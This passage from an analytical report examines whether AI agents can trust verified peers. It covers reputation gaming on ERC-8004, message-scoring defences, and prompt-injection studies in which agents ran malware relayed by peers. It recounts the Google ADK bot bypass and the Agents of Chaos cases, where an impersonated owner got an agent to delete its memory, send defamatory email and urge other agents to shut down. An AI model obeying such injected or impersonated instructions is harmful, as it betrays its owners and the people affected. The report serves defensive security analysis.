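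Even when the conditions hold, confidence shrinks with each link. Jøsang's subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain opinions, splits an opinion into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which sum to 1. From $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

If B's opinion of C's recommendations is $(b_1,d_1,u_1)$ and C's opinion of A's work is $(b_2,d_2,u_2)$, then B's opinion of A becomes

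$$b = b_1 b_2, \qquad d = b_1 d_2, \qquad u = d_1 + u_1 + b_1 u_2.$$

C's 80 good deals with A give C belief, disbelief and uncertainty about A of $(0.976, 0, 0.024)$. Suppose that eight of C's ten earlier recommendations turned out well and two badly, so B's opinion of C as a recommender is $(0.667, 0.167, 0.167)$. B's opinion of A is then $(0.650, 0, 0.350)$. Another equally good recommender between B and C lowers the belief to 0.434, and a third lowers it to 0.289. The lost belief becomes uncertainty instead of disbelief, because a bad recommender's praise isn't evidence that A is dishonest. B then has to rely more on whatever it assumes about strangers.

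C's signature on the recommendation doesn't help with this, because it is no evidence that C is a good judge.

### Many names, new names and saved-up trust

An attacker who controls one agent can create a thousand more to praise it. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this attack and showed that it is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal everyone's computing resources are. The result also covers vouching among agents. If a network admits any newcomer that $q$ existing members vouch for, an attacker with $q$ identities in the network can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

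Verified keys don't stop one owner from using a thousand agents to inflate a reputation with reviews, because each agent can have its own key and produce valid signatures. A credential helps if the issuer establishes who owns each agent. The network then has to count reviews per owner instead of limiting how many agents an owner can run, since a company may have good reasons to run a thousand.

The opposite trick is to abandon a name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed it in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a model of repeated dealings in which players can return as newcomers. The basic trade-off is simple. If $g$ is what an agent gains by cheating once, $F$ is the price of a new identity, and $V$ is how much more an established record is worth than a blank one, cheating pays whenever

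$$g > F + V.$$

When identities are free and newcomers get the same treatment as everyone else, any gain from cheating is enough to make a fresh start worthwhile. The network can raise $V$ by distrusting newcomers until they have proved themselves. This also hurts honest newcomers, but in Friedman and Resnick's model no other arrangement does substantially better. They suggest that an authority issue each person a single identifier for each setting, using cryptography that prevents even the authority from linking it to the person. This kind of verified identity prevents fresh starts, but a decentralized identifier doesn't if an operator can create new ones at will.

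An agent can behave well until it has enough to gain from cheating. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes sellers who build a good reputation on cheap sales and then cheat on expensive ones. Verified identity doesn't prevent this attack. The attack relies on it, because a reputation is only useful if others can recognize its owner. If the credential leads to a company that B can sue, the threat of a lawsuit may deter the company. It won't deter a thief who has taken over A, because the thief immediately gets the trust A earned from 80 good deals and doesn't care what happens to A's name afterward.

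### ERC-8004 in practice

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a three-part public registry standard for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run programs and record data. The standard is intended as a trust layer on top of A2A for agents with no existing relationship.

- The Identity Registry issues each agent a numbered token that points to a file listing its name, services and addresses.
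- The Reputation Registry stores ratings from the agent's clients.
- The Validation Registry lets an agent's owner ask a named validator to check a piece of work, for example by running the job again with money at stake, and records the result.

Ethereum's draft standard *ERC-8004* registers each agent as a numbered token, which its owner can sell. Ratings are attached to the token's number, so the buyer also gets the agent's reputation. The new owner's signature is then genuine, but the good ratings describe someone else's conduct.

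Successive versions made it easier to leave a rating. The August 2025 draft required everyone to register, and the agent doing the work had to authorize each client to rate it. A later draft let unregistered clients leave ratings but still required a signed authorization, which it warned would only partly prevent fake reviews. The version that went live in January 2026 dropped the authorization too, so any address can now rate an agent except the agent's owner and operators.

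Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to May 13. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

The ratings are in worse shape. They have no common scale, so the same field can hold a score out of 5, a score out of 100 or a sum of revenue in dollars. The registry's own summary function returns a plain average. To move an agent with $n$ ratings and average $m$ to a target $\tau$, an attacker needs one rating of

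$$v^{*} = (n+1)\tau - nm.$$

An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 reaches 90 after a single rating of 290, which the contract accepts. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the attacker would need 20 ratings of 100. But most agents have only a handful of ratings, so even with a cap, one more rating of 100 lifts the median agent past 90 on each of the three blockchains. On Base that rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent in the study's payment data had received about 70 cents. Both sums are tiny, but the cost of the attack doesn't rise with the amount at stake. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that anyone has lost money this way.

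Owners can easily get around the ban on rating their own agents by opening a new wallet (an account on the blockchain) and rating from there. To estimate how common this is, Xiong and colleagues traced which address first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB and 90.6% on Base. This evidence is circumstantial because strangers can share a funding source, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and wording across long lists of agents. Removing the flagged ratings leaves 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings. Among agents that kept some ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB, so some of the fake reviewing may be sabotage or careless automation.

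In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that more active agents tend to have better reputations, based on Ethereum data up to June. This pattern would appear if good agents attracted more business, but also if the operators of busy agents bought more reviews.

Xiong and colleagues recommend, but haven't tested, using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence, grouping reviewers by funding source, and requiring proof that a deal took place. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings currently include no evidence of any payment or task. Proof of payment is probably weaker than it sounds, since an owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet and recover everything except the fees. *Validation* would be better evidence because it examines the work itself, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on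 Ethereum* (2026) likewise describes the validation registry as not yet meaningfully populated.

Even with better scores, a buyer would still have to decide how much money to risk on an agent. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorizing payments in open agent markets, points out that a buyer who decides whether to pay based only on a global score has no upper limit on its losses. If a score of 95 is enough to approve a $120 refund, the same rule would also approve a $120,000 refund.

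### Scoring the message as well as the sender

A receiver can also judge each message as it arrives and build the sender's record from those judgments, without relying on anyone else's ratings. He, Dai and colleagues (2025) built such a system, A-Trust, in *To trust or not to trust*. It scores messages for violations in six areas: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality.

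The scores come from attention weights, which Gao and colleagues' detector also uses. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, takes as input the message, the task and the earlier conversation. For each of the model's 32 attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights), A-Trust measures how much attention the final position gives to the message and averages this over the model's layers, producing 32 numbers per message. For each kind of violation, He and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to estimate the probability of that violation from those numbers. The training examples came from a set of more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message broke exactly one of the six standards.

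If any probability passes its threshold, the system blocks the message. It also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over its last 20 queries.

He and colleagues tested this on small groups of agents answering physics, mathematics, programming and general questions. A-Trust caught roughly 77% to 90% of malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. One attack altered messages in transit to make the agents refuse their task. On the physics questions, with every agent connected to every other, this attack succeeded 94.6% of the time with no defence and 23.5% with message filtering. Adding the agent records reduced this to 1.4%. The records identified every malicious agent and did not mistake any honest agent for a malicious one.

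The altered messages are an odd case for an agent record, because the agent whose messages get flagged is presumably the victim of the interception. A signature on every message would have exposed the tampering without removing any agent, so checking identity is the better tool against attacks in transit.

A-Trust is weakest on factual accuracy, the standard that matters most for order 81. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flagged 33% of messages that contained no factual violation, so the system sends doubtful cases to another model that can search Google. But a search can't show whether Alice approved a refund. The message "Alice approved refunds up to $200 for this order" is also clear, relevant, unbiased and grammatical, so the other five classifiers have little to detect.

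The record has an advantage over EigenTrust because old good conduct drops out of the window and can't offset new fraud. But the threshold for removal is high. If A sends one message per query, the system removes it only when 17 out of 20 messages are flagged, so an agent that lies half the time can stay forever. He et al. discuss an attacker that behaves well at first and later turns malicious. They argue that the message filter and the accumulating violations would expose it, but they didn't test this, and a single large betrayal would leave at most one flag in the record.

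### Who may say what about whom

A reliable agent can still make claims it is not entitled to make. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, call the missing requirement standing, meaning that the speaker's verified identity entitles it to make claims about the subject. In their test case, a coding agent has to choose between two software packages, and the publisher of the worse one falsely states in its package's description that the better one is no longer under development. The statement is not forged and contains no instruction, so neither a signature check nor a filter for injected commands would catch it.

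One of the agents tested chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached, the attack still worked in 69, and in half the replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Across thirteen other models, the attack succeeded in about half of all decisions, but it fooled some models almost every time and others never.

The proposed rule takes a speaker $s$, a subject $u$ and a kind of claim $p$, and admits the claim only if

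$$s = u \quad\text{or}\quad s \in \mathrm{Authority}(p),$$

where $\mathrm{Authority}(p)$ is the set of parties that the platform has designated to make claims of that kind. A publisher may describe its own package. Only the platform may announce that somebody else's is deprecated. This is close to the "controls" premise in the logic of Burrows and colleagues, with the practical addition that a language model first has to work out from ordinary prose who and what each sentence is about. The model can make mistakes there, but after that the rule is a simple lookup, and nobody needs to find out whether the claim is true.

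Louck and colleagues rewrote each package description as a quotation from its publisher so that the agent would know who was speaking, but the attack still succeeded 72 times out of 72. The agents repeated the attribution and then reasoned as though the claim were established. Warning them that nobody had verified claims about other packages reduced the number of successes to 51, and deleting the sentence that made the claim reduced it to zero.

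In a wider test with two agents, checking standing first and deleting only the flagged sentence stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had worked, and changed none of 348 honest choices. The check adds one model call. The remaining attack succeeded because the attacker added a second sentence praising its own package, and the rule lets anyone make claims about themselves, including false ones.

The same rule handles the refund request. Nobody has designated A to report Alice's approvals, so B should disregard that claim however good A's reputation is. The drawbacks would probably be much greater than in the package tests, though, where honest descriptions rarely mentioned a competitor and the check flagged only 0.9% of pairs. Agents that hand work to one another talk constantly about third parties, including what a customer wants, what a tool returned and what a manager decided. B's operator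 would have to list the authorities for each kind of claim, and a strict list would exclude much of what A tells B.

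## When a verified agent is compromised or passes on injected text

Few operators will keep a list that strict, so B will act on much of what A tells it. This works as long as the sender is the agent that was vetted, unchanged since then (step 2), and nobody else planted the content (step 4). A stolen key or altered software breaks step 2. Step 4 fails if injected text takes over A's behaviour, or if A honestly passes on something false. B receives a properly signed request for $120 in all four cases, but they differ a lot in what B can detect and what A's operator can repair.

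### Four ways to lose $120

Suppose a thief copies A's private key from an old backup, writes a refund request for order 81 that names the thief's own bank account, and signs it. The signature verifies, because B's check only establishes that the sender has the key. Remote attestation, the signed proof of which software an agent is running, may not expose the theft. If B asks for a fresh hardware report, the thief can forward B's challenge to the real A, which still runs the right software and has the same key. If A answers challenges from anyone, the thief gets back a genuine report that names the right key. To close this gap, the report has to cover the refund request itself. Better still, the key should never leave the protected hardware, so that a thief can't copy it.

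Revocation suits this failure best. Once the issuer withdraws the certificate and B has fetched the update, B will reject messages signed with the stolen key, and A can carry on with a new one. But the money B has already paid is gone, and B has to work out which recent requests came from A. The signatures can't distinguish them because A and the thief used the same key. The best evidence is A's own log of what it sent, if the thief couldn't edit it.

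An intruder can also alter an agent without stealing its key. Suppose an intruder on A's server deletes the line in the system prompt that tells A to look up approvals. A then requests refunds that nobody approved and signs the requests as usual. Attestation can catch this, but only if it measures the system prompt as well as the program file. Revoking A's certificate stops the altered agent, but the operator has to repair the software before applying for a new one. Otherwise B will get the same bad requests, signed with a new key.

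The customer who wrote the note on order 81 needed neither a key nor access to the server, and A still passes every identity check after following the note. If A's operator revokes the key and starts a new copy of A, the new copy opens order 81 and reads the same note. The operator has to find and delete the note, along with anything A saved to its long-term memory after reading it.

A can also cause the damage without obeying the note. If its job is to send B the contents of each disputed order, it works correctly when it copies the notes field word for word and labels it as the notes field. But B will still make the payment if its model mistakes the customer's sentence for an approval or follows an instruction in it. Revoking A's certificate would then remove a working agent and leave the note in the database.

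| What went wrong | Does the signature verify? | Does attestation reveal it? | What does revocation achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copied A's key | Yes | Only if the report also covers the request | Stops the thief, and A continues with a new key |
| Someone altered A's software | Yes | Yes, for the parts it measures | Stops A until the operator repairs it |
| Injected text steers A | Yes | No | Stops A, but the text remains |
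| A honestly relays bad content | Yes | No | Removes a working agent, and the content remains |

For injected text, there is a simple way to see how little the signature contributes. Let $h$ mean that outside text steered A's message. By Bayes' rule, a valid signature changes the odds of $h$ to

$$\frac{P(h\mid \text{valid})}{P(\neg h\mid \text{valid})}=\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid h)}{P(\text{valid}\mid \neg h)}\cdot\frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)}.$$

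A signs everything it sends, so both probabilities in the middle fraction are 1 and the odds don't change. For messages that really come from A, checking the signature shouldn't change B's estimate of how likely injection is. The check is still useful because it excludes everyone without A's key, but the remaining attackers' messages all have valid signatures.

Agent Cards can carry injected text, just as free-text credentials can. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a talk on attacks against A2A, warns against copying text from an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's instructions, because a malicious card can then hijack the delegating agent, even if the card is signed.

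### Whether models obey their peers

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of how readily B's model would go along with a bad request from A. The study tested 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker always tried to get an agent with access to a computer's command line to install and run malware.

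The malicious command reached the agents in three ways. In the direct attack, the user typed it. In the document attack, an innocent user asked an ordinary question, and the agent retrieved a document with the command hidden in invisible text. In the peer attack, one agent read the poisoned document but had no command line, so it passed the command to another agent that had one.

The direct attack worked on 17 of the 18 models, the document attack on 15, and the peer attack on all 18. Llama 4 refused the command when it came from a user or a document, but ran it for another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused it only when it came from a document.

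It is easy to read too much into these totals, because each model faced six wordings of the attack, with up to three runs each, and counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once. By that standard, almost every model is vulnerable to almost every attack, and the totals for a user and a peer differ by only one model. The results for individual wordings are more informative. The most effective wording of the document attack succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 100% for the most effective wording of the peer attack.

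Lupinacci and colleagues go too far when they write that their design isolates trust between agents as the only relevant factor. The receiving agent's sole job was to run whatever the other agent sent, which wasn't true of the agents in the other two attacks. The messages also differed, since the direct and document attacks used urgent capital letters and orders to ignore prior knowledge, while the peer passed along a bare command. A model might have run the command because it trusted its peer, because its job description told it to, or because nothing in the message looked suspicious. To separate these explanations, one would give the same agent the same message and change only the sender's label. The agents also had no credentials to check, so the experiment is about peers in general, not verified ones.

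A follow-up with three of the models makes the trust explanation look even weaker. The agents in it had only a tool for testing network connections. The direct and document attacks got all three models to add the attacker's command after the network address. The peer attack failed on all three because the receiving agent kept only the address. When the tool was a file-search program that can start other programs, the peer attack worked on all three models again.

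Lupinacci and colleagues have another explanation that fits better, which is that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. In the direct attack, five models recognized the request as malicious and carried it out anyway. If this is right, B is vulnerable, because its job is to pay refunds and it has a tool for doing so.

No one seems to have repeated the comparison directly on newer models, and models from mid-2025 are a poor guide to current ones. The nearest evidence is mixed. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for staging attacks on agents, found 132 tasks on which injected text took over GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted on 119 of them and still finished the user's work. In legal tasks, however, its resistance dropped sharply when the malicious instruction looked like an ordinary step in the workflow, as a request from a colleague usually does.

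*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) ran 7,500 trials in which a request falsely claimed authority, on 15 models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 132 executions it analyses, 120 came from one older model, GPT-4.1-mini. This is encouraging, but the test's layout could also stop some models from carrying out a deletion the user had authorized, so part of the apparent resistance may come from the layout. The test also didn't compare peers with users.

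Newer models aren't reliably safer, either. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of websites that first help a coding agent and then exploit it, reports that attacks succeeded 67.9% of the time against GLM-5.3-Flash and 25.0% against an older model. The paper suggests that the newer model was more exposed because it gets things done more efficiently. In *AgentAudit* (2026), which scores agents on nine tasks, GPT-5 hit the cap for critical failures on an email task with injected text, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored above 90. B's operator would want to know which model B runs on before estimating how much harm a hijacked A could do.

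### Checks between one agent and the next

Lupinacci and colleagues deliberately gave their agents almost no protection beyond a request to work securely. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares systems with and without a check where one agent hands work to another. It tests the same attacks in four agent frameworks, LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, all running OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Three of its twelve experiments matter most for A and B.

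The experiment closest to order 81 started with a legitimate project summary in which an attacker had planted a request to read a protected file, along with a justification and a claim of administrative authority. An upstream agent extracted the request into a structured handoff. In the unprotected version, the system forwarded the handoff to a downstream agent that could read files. In all four frameworks, that agent read the file and disclosed its contents in the final report.

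In the protected version, an authorization stage first checks whether the upstream agent has the right to delegate such a request. Because the agent lacks that right, the system removes the action and the file path, and either withholds the file-reading tool or passes the report to an agent that never had that tool. The secret did not leak in any of the four frameworks.

In another experiment, this one on identity, an attacker sent a message that was openly marked as untrusted but contained a made-up approval from a trusted reviewer. When the executing agent relied on the text, it accepted the approval and created a file it shouldn't have. In the protected version, a dedicated reviewer agent examined each request and issued a structured record of the approved action, filename and request number. A coordinator checked these fields before anything ran, and rejected the forgery. Legitimate requests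 from the reviewer could still run.

Signatures would stop the attack in only one of these two experiments. If the reviewer had to sign its approvals, the forged one would fail verification because the attacker doesn't have the reviewer's key. Signatures would also stop an attack in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), where a compromised agent puts a trusted colleague's name in an editable field and the chat window displays its message with a trust badge. But in the project-summary experiment, the handoff really did come from the upstream agent. If that agent had signed it, the signature would have been valid and the file would still have leaked.

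The remaining experiment separated planning from execution. A planner without privileges read a maintenance request and wrote a free-text instruction, which went straight to an executor with a command line. An ambiguous request for remote maintenance led to a harmless connection command, which the simulated command line ran. An explicit request for a connection that would give an outsider control of the machine also reached the executor, but a detector at the last step recognized the pattern and blocked it. Removing the planner's privileges had achieved little, since its instructions could still make the executor use its own. Such a detector would not protect B, though, because it relies on malicious commands of that type having a recognizable form, and a fraudulent $120 refund looks like any other refund of that amount.

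I think the agreement among the four frameworks is closer to one result than to four, because the same small model from 2024 made the decisions in all of them. Lazer and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. They also didn't comprehensively evaluate authentication with credentials, and they report whether these attacks succeeded but not how often. The protected versions relied partly on checks written for each application, so developers who install one of the frameworks don't get the protection automatically.

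Revoking and replacing A's key would not remove false records already stored in the agents' long-term memory. In another experiment in the study, Lazer and colleagues planted such records, and the false claims appeared in 45% to 49% of later answers. The system was already unreliable, answering only 24% to 33% of questions correctly from clean records.

### A real gate that checked the account

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a toolkit for building agents, and its public code repository also used agents. One of them, adk-bot, sorted code changes, which anyone on the internet could propose. Other agents had more power and ran only when a project member or collaborator called them in a comment. *I'll Just Call You* (2026), by Lisichkin, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security, describes how an outsider could get past this restriction.

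The weak point was adk-bot's account. Google's team had connected the bot to an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so the system that guarded the powerful agents treated its comments like those of a trusted person. An outsider could submit a code change with a note addressed to whoever sorted it, and adk-bot would then post a comment that called a powerful agent and contained the outsider's instructions. The guard system correctly identified the account that posted the comment but had no way to check where the instructions came from.

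Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the setup. The model ignored his first attempts, and he succeeded only after presenting the comment as a routine part of the project's contribution guidelines. Claude Opus 4.6 is similarly vulnerable to instructions that look like normal workflow. Another researcher had already made the bot post text he chose on Google's live repository.

From there, an attacker could steal a temporary access token from the powerful agent, edit other people's comments and approve code changes as an official bot, leaving a convincing record of a review that never took place. A few days later, Google's team added new agents with the same kind of gate, and these exposed adk-bot's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud account. An attacker could therefore use injected text to steal a key, and revoking that key would stop its use but wouldn't prevent another injection.

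Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system, though Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) had demonstrated similar attacks a year earlier, including one on a system built with ADK. Google considered the danger smaller than Pillar did. In the replies that Lisichkin publishes, Google points out that a human maintainer still had to merge any malicious change, and that code went through a further internal review. It declined to pay a reward for the first report because the attack needed social engineering, but it hardened the repository. By July it had removed the newer workflows and confirmed a fix. Lisichkin doesn't report any theft.

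Google was protected here because a person had to approve the change and because an internal review didn't depend on anyone's comments. B's system has neither safeguard if B pays refunds automatically. Two weeks after Pillar published, Saboo and Dong (2026) warned developers in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that traditional perimeter security is "blind to how your agent behaves internally". Their first example of what such an agent can do is issue refunds.

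### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in a laboratory, gave them their own email accounts, persistent memory and control of a virtual machine, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers attacked the agents to try to make them fail.

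One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no memory of the earlier exchange in this channel, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access. Later, another researcher used the same trick to get Ash to email a false and defamatory emergency warning to its entire contact list.

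Verified identity is the right remedy for impersonation. Comparing the account's permanent ID with the owner's on every privileged request would have stopped the impostor in both channels, and a signature would do the same across services.

Attestation would not have helped when a researcher used a "constitution" to manipulate an agent called Ash. The researcher, who was not Ash's owner, persuaded it to co-write a set of rules for the Discord server and save a link to them in its memory. The rules were on an outside website that the researcher could edit at any time, and the researcher later added "holidays" with their own rules of conduct and a list of banned members. Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Ash had its own accounts and usual software throughout, and an attestation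 of its memory on the day it saved the link would have shown an innocent document.

The agents also resisted many attacks. One declined to spread a fake system update that hid its instructions in encoded text, then declined again when the instructions came in an image or behind false administrator tags. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, no matter how the researcher framed the request. Jarvis refused a person's request to alter stored emails, though it had earlier given that person other people's emails containing sensitive details. These cases don't provide a success rate, because Shapira and colleagues didn't document every failed attempt. They mention that several people had tried to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded.

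Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. But they confirmed their view by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor in control of the account would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence.

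### How one compromise spreads

Once B has paid the refund, it tells an accounting agent that Alice approved it, and the accounting agent may tell others. If each agent accepts and passes on a false claim with probability $q$, independently of the rest, the probability that the claim gets through $k$ handoffs is $q^k$. For four handoffs, that is 81% if $q$ is 95%, and 6% if $q$ is 50%. Adding a valid signature at each handoff doesn't change $q$ unless it makes receivers less careful, which raises $q$.

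*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured this kind of spread with a meaningless codeword. It placed five agents in a chain and counted an agent as infected once the word appeared in its output. After five rounds, the average infection rate was 96% in the LangChain framework and 94% in MetaGPT. These figures probably overstate how readily a lie would spread, since an agent has no reason to doubt or omit a meaningless codeword.

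Ideas with some content seem to spread less well. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that self-propagating ideas could divert a whole small group of coding agents from its work. But the first agent infected did much of the spreading, and the spread weakened when the idea had to pass through more agents.

Real networks also branch. If the injected text includes an instruction to pass it on, and each hijacked agent sends it to $m$ others, the number of hijacked agents grows at first whenever $mq > 1$. When each agent sends it to ten others, a success rate above 10% per message is enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Lee and Tiwari named this "prompt infection" in 2024. It adds that a hijacked agent may reword the instruction before passing it on, so B can't rely on a filter that looks for the original wording. When the agents belong to different companies, each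 company sees only its own part of the route, so B's operator can't see the database from which A got the customer's note.

Checks at each handoff can lower $q$ substantially. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents modelled on production deployments. Injection succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's architecture reduced this to 4.2%. With ten correspondents, a rate of 4.2% would put $mq$ at 0.42, below the point where an infection keeps growing. This comparison is rough, because 4.2% is an average over many attacks and an attacker would use the most effective one.

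The formula $q^k$ assumed that agents fail independently, which they often won't. Suppose B's operator adds a second agent to review every refund, and injected text fools each agent 10% of the time. If their failures have correlation $\rho$, the text fools both with probability

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance that both agents fail is 1% if the failures are independent, 5.5% at $\rho = 0.5$, and 10% if they always coincide, in which case the second agent adds no protection. Two agents on the same model will tend towards the 10% end, because a note that persuades one copy has a good chance of persuading the other. The *DTap* results suggest that mixing models helps. Of the 132 tasks on which injected text took over GPT-5.2, it also took over Claude Opus 4.6 on at most 13, although nobody ran the two models as a reviewing pair.

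Even so, two agents running on the same model can behave differently. In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it, though both ran on the same model. When they later compared notes, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and Mira agreed to stop complying with that researcher's requests about files. Agents can therefore use the same channels that spread an infection to warn each other. In the case of the supposed impostor, both agents relied on the same Discord account to check the owner's identity, and a different model would not have fixed that.

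Agents that share credentials are more likely to fail together than agents that share a model. Several of Google's workflows used the same adk-bot token, so a thief who took it from one workflow could act as any of them. If ten copies of A share a key, one theft compromises all ten, and revoking the key also stops the nine that were working properly. An operator will therefore hesitate to revoke it, which gives the thief more time. Separate keys take more work to manage, but they let the operator shut down only the copy that went wrong.

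Cleaning up is slow in any case. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, warns that a network of agents is hard to restore fully once false information has spread widely, because one agent's error can contribute to errors in the others. For order 81, somebody has to correct the accounts, any report based on them, and whatever the agents saved to memory. Signatures did nothing to prevent the fraud, but they help here by letting the accounting agent's operator prove that the claim about Alice came from B, and B's operator prove that it came from A. Nobody can trace the claim back further unless A also recorded that it got it from the notes field.

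## How language models react to a verified sender

B is usually a language model too. Ordinary code checks A's signature, then adds a line such as "sender: refund agent A, identity verified" to the text B reads. The argument for trusting verified senders concludes that the content deserves higher baseline trust, but B must use that line to decide what to do about order 81. Even if steps 1 to 4 hold for most messages, the line helps only if B responds to it sensibly.

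### Better judgement or more willingness

B might become better at telling true claims from false ones, for example by checking whether A is entitled to report Alice's approvals. Or it might just become readier to pay, whether or not Alice approved anything. If B acts on a share $H$ of true claims and a share $F$ of false ones, two numbers separate these effects:

$$\text{readiness} = \frac{H+F}{2}, \qquad \text{discrimination} = H-F.$$

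The figures in this table are invented.

| | Acts on true claims | Acts on false claims | Readiness | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points |
| Credential makes B readier to act | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Credential makes B a better judge | 70% | 10% | 40% | 60 points |

The readier B would look better in a test that used only true claims, since it pays 80% of them, and reckless in a test that used only false ones. Only a test with both kinds of claim can show that B's judgement hasn't changed. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) observes that studies of authority bias in language models mostly measure how often a model follows a source with a given label, a rate that can't separate the two effects on its own.

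Extra readiness can still be useful. Suppose 500 requests come from verified agents, which make false claims 2% of the time, and 500 from unverified agents, which do so 20% of the time. B pays verified agents at the rates in the table's second row and the others at the rates in the first. Overall, it pays 71% of true claims and 22% of false ones, so discrimination rises from 40 points to 49, even though B can't judge any single message better than before. If the two groups' false-claim rates are swapped, discrimination falls to 31 points. Attackers who target verified senders would lower discrimination in this way.

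### The same claim in two worlds

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on how models react to a verified sender, using tasks like their $100 reimbursement. Separate experiments varied the three structures in their framework (communication, authorization and execution), and others varied what a message said about its sender. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, but only half the experiments produced usable results from all four.

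In each task, a hidden record settles whether the claim is true. The model reads the claim and a snapshot of the record that may be out of date. It can take the protected action (such as paying), take a safe step (such as asking for confirmation), or do nothing. Every task comes as a pair of worlds. The hidden record supports the claim in one and contradicts it in the other, but the model reads the same text in both.

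This design measures readiness cleanly, but it can't detect better discrimination. The prompts are identical in both worlds, so no model can tell them apart, and any difference in results is due to chance. A test of discrimination would need a visible difference between the prompts, such as an order record that conflicts with the claim. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs measure reliance on visible claims. A gap near zero therefore confirms that the set-up worked and is no evidence that the models are poor judges.

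The placement study compared unsigned claims with claims that carried an authenticated delegation, across 24 tasks and 1,008 model calls. With the delegation, Claude acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. Both models also acted on true claims more often, by similar amounts. The gap between true and false claims stayed within 4.2 points, or one task out of 24. No other model passed the study's validity checks.

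The study can't show how much of the rise came from verified identity alone, because the delegation both authenticated the sender and gave it authority to approve. A model that acts more often on a properly delegated approval may be doing what its operator wants, so even a rise of that size isn't strong evidence that models trust verified senders too much.

A later study tested the sender information with no authority attached. It gave Claude, Nemotron and Llama five versions of that information on 60 tasks, both when the claim was false and when it was true. Each cell shows how often the model chose the protected action, first when the claim was false and then when it was true.

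| What the message showed about its sender | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unsigned) | 0% / 0% | 50% / 57% | 98% / 95% |
| Unsupported talk of authority | 0% / 0% | 50% / 47% | 98% / 98% |
| Verified identity | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 98% |
| A stale or out-of-scope credential | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 47% / 48% |
| Metadata that conferred nothing | 0% / 0% | 83% / 83% | 95% / 98% |

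The effect of verified identity varied by model. Claude never acted and Llama nearly always did, with or without it. With verified identity, Nemotron stopped acting on both true and false claims, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. It also acted much more often when it saw the empty metadata, which Zhu and colleagues had intended as a neutral control. Nemotron may have been reacting to the format or wording of the cues, so these results don't show that identity verification caused its caution.

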